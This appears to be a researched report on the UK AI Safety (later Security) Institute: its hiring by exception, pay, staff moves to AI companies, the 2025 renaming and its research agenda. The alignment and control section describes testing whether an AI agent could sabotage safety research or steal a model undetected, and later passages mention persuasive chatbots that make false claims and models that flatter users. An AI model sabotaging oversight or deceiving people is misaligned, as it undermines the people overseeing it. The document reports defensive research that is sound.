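| Executive Officer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 16 |

The list and the count differ by one Grade 7 post, which DSIT could have filled between 20 and 30 August, so the figure of 15 is probably correct. DSIT withheld every name on the list except that of one senior official, and the covering text may count only the 14 withheld names.

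The list shows that the new ministers did not stop specialists from joining the institute during the government's first weeks. It is weaker evidence that ministers wanted more specialists, because recruitment can take months and the institute may have chosen some or all of the five before the election. Nothing in the list suggests that Kyle approved them personally.

The list also does not show whether the institute grew, because it leaves out anyone hired through open competition and anyone who left. The job titles are generic, so readers cannot tell a specialist in biological weapons from a software engineer. DSIT called the summer's number "typical for the department" but gave no earlier figures. It said many of its recent exceptions were short-term hires for the institute who had skills the civil service otherwise lacked.

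### The dispute over appointments

Journalists and members of the public asked about these appointments because of a political argument that had little to do with AI. That summer the Conservatives accused Labour of using exceptions to the usual hiring rules to give civil service jobs to its friends. The BBC's *Watchdog 'largely satisfied' after cronyism row review* describes three disputed cases. In one, Ian Corfield, a former banker who had donated £20,000 to Labour, took a temporary Treasury job helping to organise an investment summit. In another, Jess Sargeant moved from Labour Together, a think tank close to the party, to a senior post in the Cabinet Office team responsible for propriety and the constitution.

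The third case was in the institute's own ministry, DSIT, which made Emily Middleton a director general. She is the senior official named at the top of the list that also includes the institute's five recruits. She had been a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy that paid for her to work in Kyle's office while Labour was in opposition. This counted as a donation in kind of more than £65,000. Starmer defended the disputed appointments as getting "the right people in the right places", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Civil service appointments watchdog to audit Labour-era hires*.

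The Civil Service Commission opened its review on 30 August. In its letter to departments, it cited interest in several recent appointments and the importance of public trust in them (Civil Service Commission, 2024). It asked 70 departments and other bodies to give details of the exceptions they had made on their own authority in July and August, and to explain how they had approved them.

The results came out in November, in the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). Departments had made 550 such appointments in the two months, compared with the 1,096 they would have made at the previous year's average rate. The Commission found two breaches of the rules, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office, and was "largely satisfied" with how departments approved exceptions. But it found that some departments had given people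 the maximum two-year term without explaining why they could not hold an open competition sooner.

These findings have little bearing on the disputed case in DSIT, because the review covered only posts below director level and Middleton's was above it. Departments need the Commission's advance approval for exceptions at her level, so a review of the exceptions they had made by themselves could not include hers. The Commission also did not reconsider any individual decision. Henry Newman, a former adviser to Conservative ministers, called the review "something of a whitewash" and said that the total number of exceptions was irrelevant to whether people linked to donations had received jobs.

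A Labour source told the BBC that the Conservatives had made more than four times as many appointments without competition each month. The Commission's comparison with the previous year suggests they made about twice as many.

The review covered the institute's appointments because all five were at middle grades. The Commission listed "technical staff", the generic title DSIT used for the institute's recruits, among the typical job titles for temporary exceptions. It did not name the institute or criticise its hiring. Its warning about unexplained two-year terms could have caused difficulty for the institute, which relied on fixed-term specialists, because managers would now have to justify the length of each contract more fully.

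The dispute may have slowed some appointments, but after it ended the institute could still recruit senior specialists without open competition. Ilott and Leung ended their November review with an invitation to apply for jobs. In April 2025 the institute appointed a head of testing by exception for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025). It did so under a class approval, which lets a department make several such appointments with one advance permission.

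### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Clifford's plan for the economy, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, was the first full statement of what Labour wanted from AI. The government published it on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations. The plan could have left the institute without a clear purpose, but Clifford counted "global leadership on AI safety and governance via the AI Safety Institute" among Britain's existing strengths.

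Clifford recommended that the government continue to support and grow the institute. According to BCS's *AI opportunities action plan*, this was so that it could maintain and expand its research on testing models, the foundations of safety and making society more resilient. He did not propose giving the institute a new role in promoting the AI industry.

He also gave them an economic reason to do so. As Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* summarises the argument, stable and well-designed regulation encourages companies to invest in AI and use it, and supporting the institute was one way to provide such regulation. A government that cared mainly about growth could therefore keep the institute without sharing Sunak's worries about catastrophe. eWeek complained that the plan scarcely mentioned safety, which fairly describes its emphasis. But one favourable recommendation in a plan about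 growth may have helped the institute more than several in a plan about safety, because ministers wanted growth most.

Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations, according to HT World, although BCS records that the government only partly agreed to one about visas for graduates. In its formal reply, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government promised to increase the country's public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. It had shelved the Conservatives' public computing projects five months earlier. A new supercomputer would double the capacity of the AI Research Resource, and DSIT would choose a site and suppliers during 2025.

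The government also repeated its promise to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government now planned to consult in spring 2025 on regulating the most powerful models. Spring 2025 was at least seven months after Kyle had first said the consultation would come "shortly".

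## How the institute hires, pays and loses specialists

In Labour's first weeks in government, the institute used a legal exception to hire five technical staff without open competition. It has since used the same kind of exception to hire some of its best-paid specialists. This lets it hire quickly under any government, but the contracts normally last two years at most, so it must regularly renew them or find replacements.

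### Hiring without open competition

The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* requires a panel of at least two people in an ordinary open competition to assess candidates against published criteria, rank them and offer the job to whoever comes first. A department that wants to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary must first ask the Commission. These rules make it hard to hire quickly or to improve an offer for an outstanding candidate.

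The Commission allows ten exceptions under section 12 of the 2010 Act, and Exception 1, for temporary appointments, matters most here. It lets a department appoint someone for up to two years without a full competition when the job is so urgent or short that holding one would be impractical or disproportionate.

Exception 4, for highly specialist skills, looks like a closer match for AI researchers, but departments rarely send the Civil Service Commission requests under it. The Commission (2025) counted five in its annual report for 2024–25, compared with 180 under Exception 1. Both exceptions have a two-year limit, so the choice makes little difference to the person hired.

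A department can make many of these appointments on its own authority. It needs the Commission's approval in advance if:

- the job is at Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the grade of a director, or above
- the salary reaches the minimum for that band, whatever the grade of the job
- the department wants to keep someone for more than two years, or to change a contract that the Commission approved under either of the first two rules
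- the same person had another appointment by exception within the previous 12 months

The salary rule affects institute staff who rank far below a director. The minimum was £88,000 in March 2018, and an experienced engineer at the institute can earn well over £100,000.

### Class approvals

Asking the Civil Service Commission about each well-paid engineer would have taken up much of the time the institute saved by not holding a competition. The institute raised this problem with the Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists are used to employers who take about a week from application to first day. DSIT argued that the institute had to build its team fast to meet an urgent goal, and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government.

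The Commission and the institute then tried out class approvals, which give a department a set number of exceptions before it knows whom it will appoint. For a research engineer whose salary is above the minimum for Pay Band 2, the process works like this:

1. The institute checks that the job is of a type the approval covers.
2. It puts candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, as the approval requires.
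3. DSIT appoints the chosen candidate without sending the case to the Commission.
4. DSIT reports the appointment to the Commission, which later publishes the person's name, job title and length of contract.

The Commission started with a few posts and allowed more once the institute improved its reporting. It called this "earned autonomy" and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals across government in 2024–25. One lets the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians for up to five years to learn about building and running nuclear-powered submarines, so the Commission can allow appointments longer than two years when it sees a reason to.

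Both sides had an interest in presenting the pilot as a success. The Commission's account includes praise from Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, but does not give how many posts it allowed or mention any appointment that broke the conditions. The Commission's 2024–25 audit rated DSIT's recruitment as a whole "fair", the second-highest of four ratings. The Cabinet Office, which took responsibility for the institute in July 2026, was rated one level lower, "needs improvement".

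Even with these approvals, the institute is unlikely to hire anyone within a week. AISI's August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists six stages. Candidates send a CV and a short note, have a screening interview and complete a take-home test. They then discuss the test with a current programme manager, have a behavioural interview and speak to a senior leader. The successful candidate also needs security clearance, which normally requires having lived in Britain for the past five years.

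### Fifteen appointments in 2025

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists the best-paid people whom departments appointed under these approvals between April and September 2025. Fifteen of the 33 entries are for the institute, more than for any other programme. All fifteen received 24-month contracts under Exception 1. The other 18 entries, from four departments and agencies, are all secondments, which are loans of staff from outside employers.

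| Type of work | People | Job titles |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 7 | Head of alignment, research lead, senior research scientist, lead research engineer, two research engineers, data scientist |
| Software | 4 | Two software engineers, software engineering lead, software engineering manager |
| Testing, security and coordination | 4 | Head of testing, chief information security officer, technical programme manager, technical engagement lead |

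Some of these jobs fit awkwardly with an exception meant for urgent or short-term needs, because an institute that ministers had called permanent will always need a head of testing and someone to protect its information. A critic could reasonably ask why the institute did not advertise such posts in the normal way, especially after the Commission's 2024 review criticised some departments for giving two-year terms without explanation. The best answer is probably that a temporary appointment fills the job quickly while the department prepares a competition. The list does not show whether any competition followed.

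The dates in the list are when DSIT notified the Commission, so some people may have started earlier. Six of the institute's entries are dated 24 October, more than three weeks after the period ended, perhaps because DSIT reported them late. If the contracts began around the time of notification, they will end between April and October 2027, so all fifteen would have had months left when Burnham became prime minister.

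The institute made at least fifteen appointments by exception in those months. The Civil Service Commission's list leaves out people whose names it withholds for confidentiality and anyone who earned less than the Pay Band 2 minimum. The Commission has also published a list for October 2025 to March 2026.

The institute also seems to use open competition. AISI's April 2026 advert for a cyber security researcher used the standard wording about recruiting on merit through fair and open competition. It also said AISI would keep a reserve list of good candidates for 12 months, as the rules for competitions allow. In spring 2024, by contrast, AISI advertised technical jobs as "Temporary (not fair and open)", for 12 to 24 months. People could apply for these jobs, but the process did not meet the legal test for open competition.

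The April advert did not offer visa sponsorship, although according to AISI's *Careers*, the institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles. The recruitment route the institute chooses may therefore affect who can apply, but one advert is not enough to show that the recruitment rules cause this difference.

### When a two-year contract ends

A researcher who joined on 1 August 2024 for the full two years would have served under two prime ministers and two technology secretaries:

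| Date | Change in government | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Kyle has been technology secretary for four weeks | The contract begins |
| 14 February 2025 | DSIT renames the institute | None |
| September 2025 | Kendall replaces Kyle | None |
| 20 July 2026 | Burnham replaces Starmer | None, with 11 days left |
| 21 July 2026 | Burnham gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for the institute | None, with 10 days left |
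| 31 July 2026 | None | The contract ends unless the Commission has approved an extension |

Unlike a special adviser, the researcher is safe from each of these political changes, but still needs a new contract by a fixed date.

DSIT appointed five technical staff between 4 July and 19 August 2024 who could stay for at most two years without the Commission's agreement. If they were given the full two years, their contracts ended between early July and mid-August 2026, in the weeks around Burnham's arrival. Anyone who left then might have seemed to be leaving because of the new government, even if their contract had run out.

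To keep the researcher beyond July 2026, the institute's ministry would have had to ask the Commission for an extension, which the Commission seldom refuses. In 2024–25 it considered 282 requests from across government to extend contracts it had already approved at Pay Band 2, or to keep less senior people beyond two years or their previously approved term. It approved 257 in full and 19 in part, and refused six.

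These figures may be too encouraging, because departments request extensions only for people they want to keep. Secondments also made up 82% of the extension requests at Pay Band 2, and the institute's fifteen recruits were not on secondment. Still, the Commission looks like a smaller obstacle than the other two conditions for an extension: the researcher must want to stay, and the ministry must have the money and make the request.

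Departments can also seek approval for extensions too late. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) records that the Commission retrospectively approved an 18-month extension for someone on secondment to the Treasury. The Commission's auditors found that extending contracts without prior approval was a common serious breach across the civil service.

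A temporary researcher who wanted a permanent post would normally have to win an open competition for it. Exception 10 lets departments make some temporary staff permanent, but for people appointed under Exception 1 it covers only administrative and industrial jobs at the two lowest grades. A researcher who left would need the Commission's approval to return on another temporary contract within 12 months.

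Fixed terms let the institute hire a specialist for a project without committing itself for decades, and change its mix of skills as AI develops. But they also give a hostile government an easy way to shrink the institute. The ministry could stop asking for extensions and let the contracts expire over two years, without dismissing anyone or making an announcement.

### What the institute pays

The institute divides technical pay into a base salary and a technical allowance. The researcher receives both as ordinary pay and can spend the allowance on anything. The difference matters for the pension, because the institute's contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone. The August 2026 advert gives this scale, to which the last column adds the pension contribution that follows from it:

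| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | About £21,600 |

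The allowance makes up roughly 40% to 50% of the total salary, and the institute pays pension contributions only on the base salary. At Level 7, the contribution is about £21,600, but it would be about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the whole salary. A candidate comparing the institute with another public employer should therefore look at the base salary as well as the total.

Specialists' base salaries are close to those of the institute's other officials. In March 2026 AISI advertised a policy job, *Strategy Lead*, at between £54,415 and £64,995. A technical specialist at Level 5 then had a base salary of £55,805, but received at least £105,000 with the allowance. The allowance lets the institute pay specialists far more without raising everyone's pay at the same grade.

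The total salaries for Levels 4 to 6 have not risen since spring 2024, when the advertised range was £85,000 to £135,000. Inflation has since reduced their value, although individuals may have moved up a level. Between April and August 2026 the institute raised base salaries and cut allowances by the same amounts. At Level 5 this left pay before tax unchanged but added about £1,700 a year to the employer's pension contribution.

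These salaries are high for the civil service but low for the market the institute recruits from, a problem Hogarth had faced from the start. Advertised salaries understate the gap because AI companies often also give staff shares, which the institute cannot do. A company can therefore become harder to compete with as its value rises, even if its salaries stay the same.

The institute tries to make up for this by offering researchers early access to models from several companies, plenty of computing power and freedom from the pressure to build products. Geoffrey Irving led a team at OpenAI and later left DeepMind for the institute, as he recalls in *Why I joined AISI*.

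When he moved, Irving expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he cared about was better done inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave two years later, he called this "a bad take". He still thought companies were the easiest place for work that needs full access to the newest models. But he had come to think their safety teams pursued a narrow range of ideas, which left more for independent researchers to do than he had expected. Irving was using the essay to recruit his successor, so he had reason to make the job sound attractive.

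### Growth and departures

The institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and, according to AISI's *About*, more than 100 technical staff in June 2026. Taken at face value, these figures mean the team roughly tripled in 25 months, a net gain of almost three people a month.

The real growth in researchers may have been smaller, because "technical staff" can include software engineers and security specialists as well as researchers. The figures also come from well before and well after the main political changes, so they don't show whether the number dipped after Labour took office in 2024 or after the name change in 2025.

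The institute does not publish a turnover rate or an average length of stay. It advertised terms of 12 to 24 months, so anyone who joined on those terms before May 2024 would have reached the end of that contract by May 2026. To grow as it did, the institute must have extended many of those contracts, given people new ones or found replacements, but the public figures do not show how often it did each.

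Its senior researchers' moves are easier to follow. Irving was still chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the institute listed him as a former chief scientist. It also listed Yarin Gal, whose position after the 2024 election had been unclear, as a former research director. Chris Summerfield, the other research director from 2024, was still in that post in June. Leung also stayed, moving from chief technology officer to vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

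Irving left around the time the prime minister changed, but he gave family reasons. He was moving back to the San Francisco area to start a non-profit for alignment research, and would keep advising the institute. He also wrote that working inside government had become easier in many ways because good results had earned the institute more freedom. Nothing in his account points to a political dispute, though he would probably have been tactful about an employer he was still advising.

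The institute was looking for senior researchers that autumn. In October its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* had eight listings, including one that invited expressions of interest from possible research directors. At least four of the eight invited expressions of interest with no specific job attached, so the number of listings is a poor measure of how many posts were vacant.

People who leave can still be useful to the institute. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, now manages a fellowship at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, that helps people enter AI safety research. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that more than 400 civil servants have taken a course he developed with a colleague at AISI. Wallich warned that public bodies were adding safety staff more slowly than private companies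 were expanding AI research.

### Moves between government and AI companies

The institute needs people who know how AI companies work, and many of them have worked for one. Its April 2026 advert listed Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as former employers of its senior researchers. The worry is that someone testing a company's model may have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to work there. Two-year contracts make the last problem worse, because researchers who cannot count on staying have to think about their next employer, and the companies whose models the institute tests are among the most likely.

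Some safeguards apply when people join. Hogarth, for example, agreed to sell his AI investments. After its 2024 review, the Civil Service Commission told departments to consider conflicts of interest thoroughly whenever they appoint by exception, and to plan for what happens when the contract ends. In a follow-up that began in December 2025, it judged that about half of the organisations it regulates had fully carried out its recommendations and the rest had partly done so.

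The institute's use of temporary appointments may also help limit conflicts of interest. Someone on secondment still has an outside employer, which may keep paying their salary. All fifteen people on the 2025 list took temporary civil service jobs instead, so none was on loan from a company whose models the institute might test.

The Business Appointment Rules cover the jobs that officials take after leaving government. A department can impose a waiting period or restrict what its former officials do for a new employer. DSIT published its decisions on five departures in 2025 by people going to new employers, including two who joined Anthropic, and one more on an official who became self-employed. It did not describe any of the six as institute staff, but the two Anthropic cases show how differently it applied the rules:

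- Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's policy team 18 days after leaving in February 2025. DSIT took her off live policy discussions at once, barred her from dealing with the government for three months and restricted her lobbying for a year. She could still work on an agreement that the government had recently made with Anthropic.
- James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, joined Anthropic's technical staff the day after he left in December 2025. DSIT told him to stay out of commercial discussions involving his new employer while still an official and not to use privileged information afterwards. It imposed no waiting period and no lobbying ban.

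Lobbying restrictions suit policy officials, whose contacts are valuable to a company. But a researcher from the institute could also bring a company knowledge of how the institute tests models, or of weaknesses it has found in a rival's unreleased system. The ban on using privileged information covers this in principle, but the government would find it hard to tell whether someone had broken it.

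A longer waiting period would be easier to enforce, but it would discourage recruits. They would be agreeing to a two-year job that pays less than a company would, followed by a period without work in their own field.

The published decisions cannot show how many institute staff have joined AI companies. According to DSIT, they cover only officials in the two lower bands of the Senior Civil Service, or at an equivalent level, and special advisers of similar rank. The five technical recruits from summer 2024 were all below that level, so none would be listed if they left for a company. It is also unclear whether "equivalent" includes an engineer in a middle-grade job who earns a director's salary.

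Since 13 October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has also given independent advice on how the government applies these rules and scrutinised the results, a role it announced in *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*. The Commission, which approves the institute's best-paid temporary appointments, therefore now also helps oversee where civil servants go next.

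## The change of name in February 2025 and the work that followed

Peter Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a month after the government had agreed to keep supporting and expanding it. He promised that its work "won't change". Most of the work continued, and research on alignment and AI's effects on society grew. The main exception was bias, which ministers ruled out as a focus and the institute omitted from its next research plan.

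### What Kyle announced

According to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the speech, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and announced a separate agreement with Anthropic.

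The government presented the announcement as both continuity and a "reset". Ian Hogarth, who remained chair, stressed continuity, saying the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament in two documents with slightly different wording. In the written statement, which UK Parliament published on 24 February, he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In a letter of the same date to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on such issues. The statement describes bias as never central to the work, while the letter sets a limit on future work.

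In both documents Kyle said that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that an AI system is trustworthy.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The 2023 founding document had already included open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, but it had not mentioned the country of origin. The institute has since tested several Chinese models. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment of one of them, Kimi K3, with the American institute, which has been called CAISI since 2025.

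Near the end of his letter, Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI safety and warned that danger might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves". He wrote that the government could not ignore such risks. The passage gave the institute's managers written support for continuing to study loss of control.

### Three documents compared

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, its first research plan under that name, on 6 May 2025. The table compares the plan with Kyle's letter and with the founding document that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented in November 2023.

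| Risk or task | Founding document, November 2023 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Included | Included | Included | Kept |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Included | Included | Included, with details withheld | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Included | Criminal misuse included; child abuse material an "emerging area" | Added |
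| Loss of human control | Included | Included, as risks from the models themselves | Included, with separate work on control and alignment | Expanded |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Not mentioned | Included | Kept |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Not mentioned | Included, as "human influence" | Renamed |
| Wider effects on society | Democracy and trust in institutions | Not mentioned | Jobs, markets, infrastructure and overreliance on AI | Kept, with different topics |
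| Bias and discrimination | Included | Ruled out as a focus | Not included | Dropped |
| Privacy harms | Included | Not mentioned | Not included | Dropped |
| A way for the public to report harms | Suggested | Not mentioned | Not included | Dropped |

The letter is much shorter than the other two documents, so leaving a topic out of it means little. Kyle did not mention safeguards or persuasion, but both were in the agenda ten weeks later. The technology trade association techUK reports in its summary, *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), that he praised the agenda when it came out, so he does not seem to have meant his letter as a complete list.

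Bias is different because Kyle excluded it explicitly. The founding document had promised tests for biased outputs and discrimination, and had suggested tools for finding bias in training data. Neither appears in the agenda. But bias was only one part of the 2023 document's section on societal effects, and the institute kept other parts, as well as its three original functions of testing, research and sharing information. Ministers narrowed the mandate without removing any of its four main areas.

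The audience for the institute's findings narrowed too. In 2023 the department wanted the institute to share information with regulators, universities, charities and the public, as well as governments and companies. The agenda lists three main routes for the research to have an effect: policymakers, international standards and AI developers. It also singles out the US government as a partner. The institute still published research that anyone could read, but serving the public directly was no longer one of its main aims.

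The meaning of "security" changed as well. The founding document defined "AI safety" as preventing almost any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It used "AI security" much more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems from attack or theft. Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country from weapons, crime and hostile uses of AI. Nearly everything he listed in Munich was safety work by the 2023 definitions.

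### The criminal misuse team

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition, but in July 2025, five months after Kyle announced it, the institute was still advertising for a research scientist, an engineer and someone to lead the work (AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*).

The May agenda describes some testing that had already begun. The institute and other parts of government wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without auditors noticing. Researchers reworded the questions many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as a substantial response, an insubstantial one or a refusal. This measured how willing a model was to help, but not whether its help would be useful to a criminal. The tests used only text and asked only one question at a time.

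The team's next published test dealt with the last of these limits. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, used longer conversations to test how far models could help with three complex crimes, including a romance scam. They developed the scenarios with experts in law enforcement and policy. Such tests are useful partly because real cases reveal little. In its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the institute pointed out that fraudsters hide what they do and that reports of AI-assisted fraud often do not identify the model.

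Work on child sexual abuse moved more slowly than the Munich announcement suggested. Ministers had presented it as one of the team's main subjects, but in May the institute was only "exploring" how it could help. It published its approach in December 2025, ten months after the announcement.

### Alignment and control

*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune on the day of the Munich speech, said that the institute no longer seemed focused on the possibility of AI "running amok". This was a reasonable reading, since the press release does not mention the subject, but it soon proved wrong. On 11 March the institute published its approach to reducing misuse and loss of control. In April it released research on controlling AI agents, and DSIT reported the appointment of a head of alignment.

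The agenda divides work on this problem into two kinds. In control research, researchers assume that an AI system may have harmful aims and study whether monitoring and restrictions can still prevent damage. The institute built copies of the kind of software environment AI companies use, so that researchers could test whether an AI agent could sabotage safety research or steal a model without being caught. It released these environments as free software called ControlArena.

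Alignment research tries to prevent the harmful aims from arising. The institute's researchers concentrated on honesty, because a dishonest system could hide other problems. They looked for mathematical proofs that a system would be honest if its training fully ran its course, and planned experiments to find out whether real training gets that far. They wanted methods that would work even for "superintelligence", which means AI far more capable than people. This was an ambitious aim for a body that had just taken "safety" out of its name, and whose founding document had not included alignment among its examples of research.

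The institute also began to pay for alignment research elsewhere. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and if the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average was about £450,000. The successful applicants included:

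- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, which is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them
- economists at Yale and MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control
- researchers at Stanford, who are trying to make the results of training easier to predict

Bengio was also on the institute's advisory board, a possible conflict of interest. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, but the announcement does not say whether the institute took any special steps with the one involving him.

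The Alignment Project shows that the institute's interest in alignment survived the change of name, but the project's own future is less certain. In February 2026 the institute said applications for a second round would open that summer. By August it had closed applications and thought it "unlikely" that it would run a similar programme in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. It expected to offer other academic grants instead. The institute gave no reason for the reversal. The change became visible around the time Burnham took office, but nothing apart from timing connects the two events.

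### Societal research and the persuasion study

Meyer also wrote that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". Seven weeks later, the institute announced 20 grants for research on such risks. It had invited applications in October 2024, so ministers could have cancelled the scheme after the renaming but did not.

By July 2025 the institute also had a new Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people and organisations were using advanced AI and give the government evidence about the risks. The institute's examples of these risks included AI tools undermining learning in schools and AI agents making financial markets less stable.

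The best test of Kyle's promise is a study of political persuasion, because it was expensive, politically sensitive and under way when the name changed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot good at changing people's political views. Five of its ten authors were at the institute, and the others were at British and American universities. *Science* published the study in December 2025.

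The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on a political issue, such as immigration or tax, and then discussed it with one of 19 AI models. In the main test group, the model had instructions to persuade them of a particular view. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They measured the effect in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

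| Comparison | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading a 200-word message by it | 2.9 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train a model | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

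The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size but had different post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model responds. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from using 100 times as much computing power. Post-training also made a small, freely available model more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the small model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o.

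Using personal information to tailor arguments made little difference, although many people fear that AI will win over voters this way. Models were most persuasive when they made a large number of factual claims, and many of these claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people.

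The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Effects outside the study could be much smaller, because the participants were paid and few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot at length.

The fieldwork ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025, so it began before the renaming and ended after it. Those dates alone are modest evidence of continuity, since managers often let a project finish after its subject has lost support. But the third experiment used a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025, so at least part of it must have taken place after the change of name. The institute was still studying AI's influence on voters when ministers were describing it as a body concerned with weapons and crime.

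In 2026 the institute published studies on similar subjects, which cannot have been left over from before the change of name. They covered chatbots that flatter their users and whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask.

### Publications and posts

The institute's list of blog posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, roughly shows how the balance of its work changed. Between the renaming and October 2026, the institute published four posts under the heading "Human Influence", compared with one in the year before the renaming. It also published three mainly about fraud, child abuse material and other crime. By this measure, the new criminal misuse team did not displace the older research on persuasion.

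A larger shift towards cyber security came later. None of the titles from 2025 contains the word "cyber", while ten from the first ten months of 2026 do. If the new name had caused the shift, it would probably have shown up sooner. The more likely cause is progress in AI models, since the institute found in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

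Bias also seems to have been a small part of the institute's work before the renaming. None of the roughly 25 posts from that period mentions it in the title or summary. The institute may still have done some work on bias, because a post can cover more than its summary does and the institute does not publish everything. But ministers seem to have given up a promise of future work more than an active programme.

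The job titles of the best-paid recruits of 2025 are similar evidence. Besides the head of alignment, the Civil Service Commission listed a data scientist for societal resilience and a lead research engineer for societal impacts. DSIT reported the engineer's appointment in October, eight months after the renaming. Criminal misuse appears in none of the 15 job titles on the list, although the list leaves out lower-paid staff. The Commission also still called the employer the "AI Safety Institute".

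### Why ministers changed the name

Many people saw the new name as a message to Washington. Axios (2025) reported the plan on 13 February, two days after the Paris AI Action Summit ended. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described the renaming as part of a British effort to "better align with the US", and Meyer thought Britain was falling into "lockstep" with Donald Trump.

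Kyle's wording supports this explanation. He ruled out a focus on freedom of speech, although the founding document had never given the institute any work on that subject. He was most plausibly trying to reassure people who suspected the institute of doing such work. The Trump administration was an obvious audience, though Kyle may also have had British critics in mind. Kyle himself said the new name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". The government said it had refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal with harder questions about national security.

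Others saw a real retreat from work on social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Sunak said in 2023 that the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. This contradicts Kyle's claim that security had always been the priority. But the persuasion study and the Societal Resilience Team show that the retreat was mostly limited to bias and privacy.

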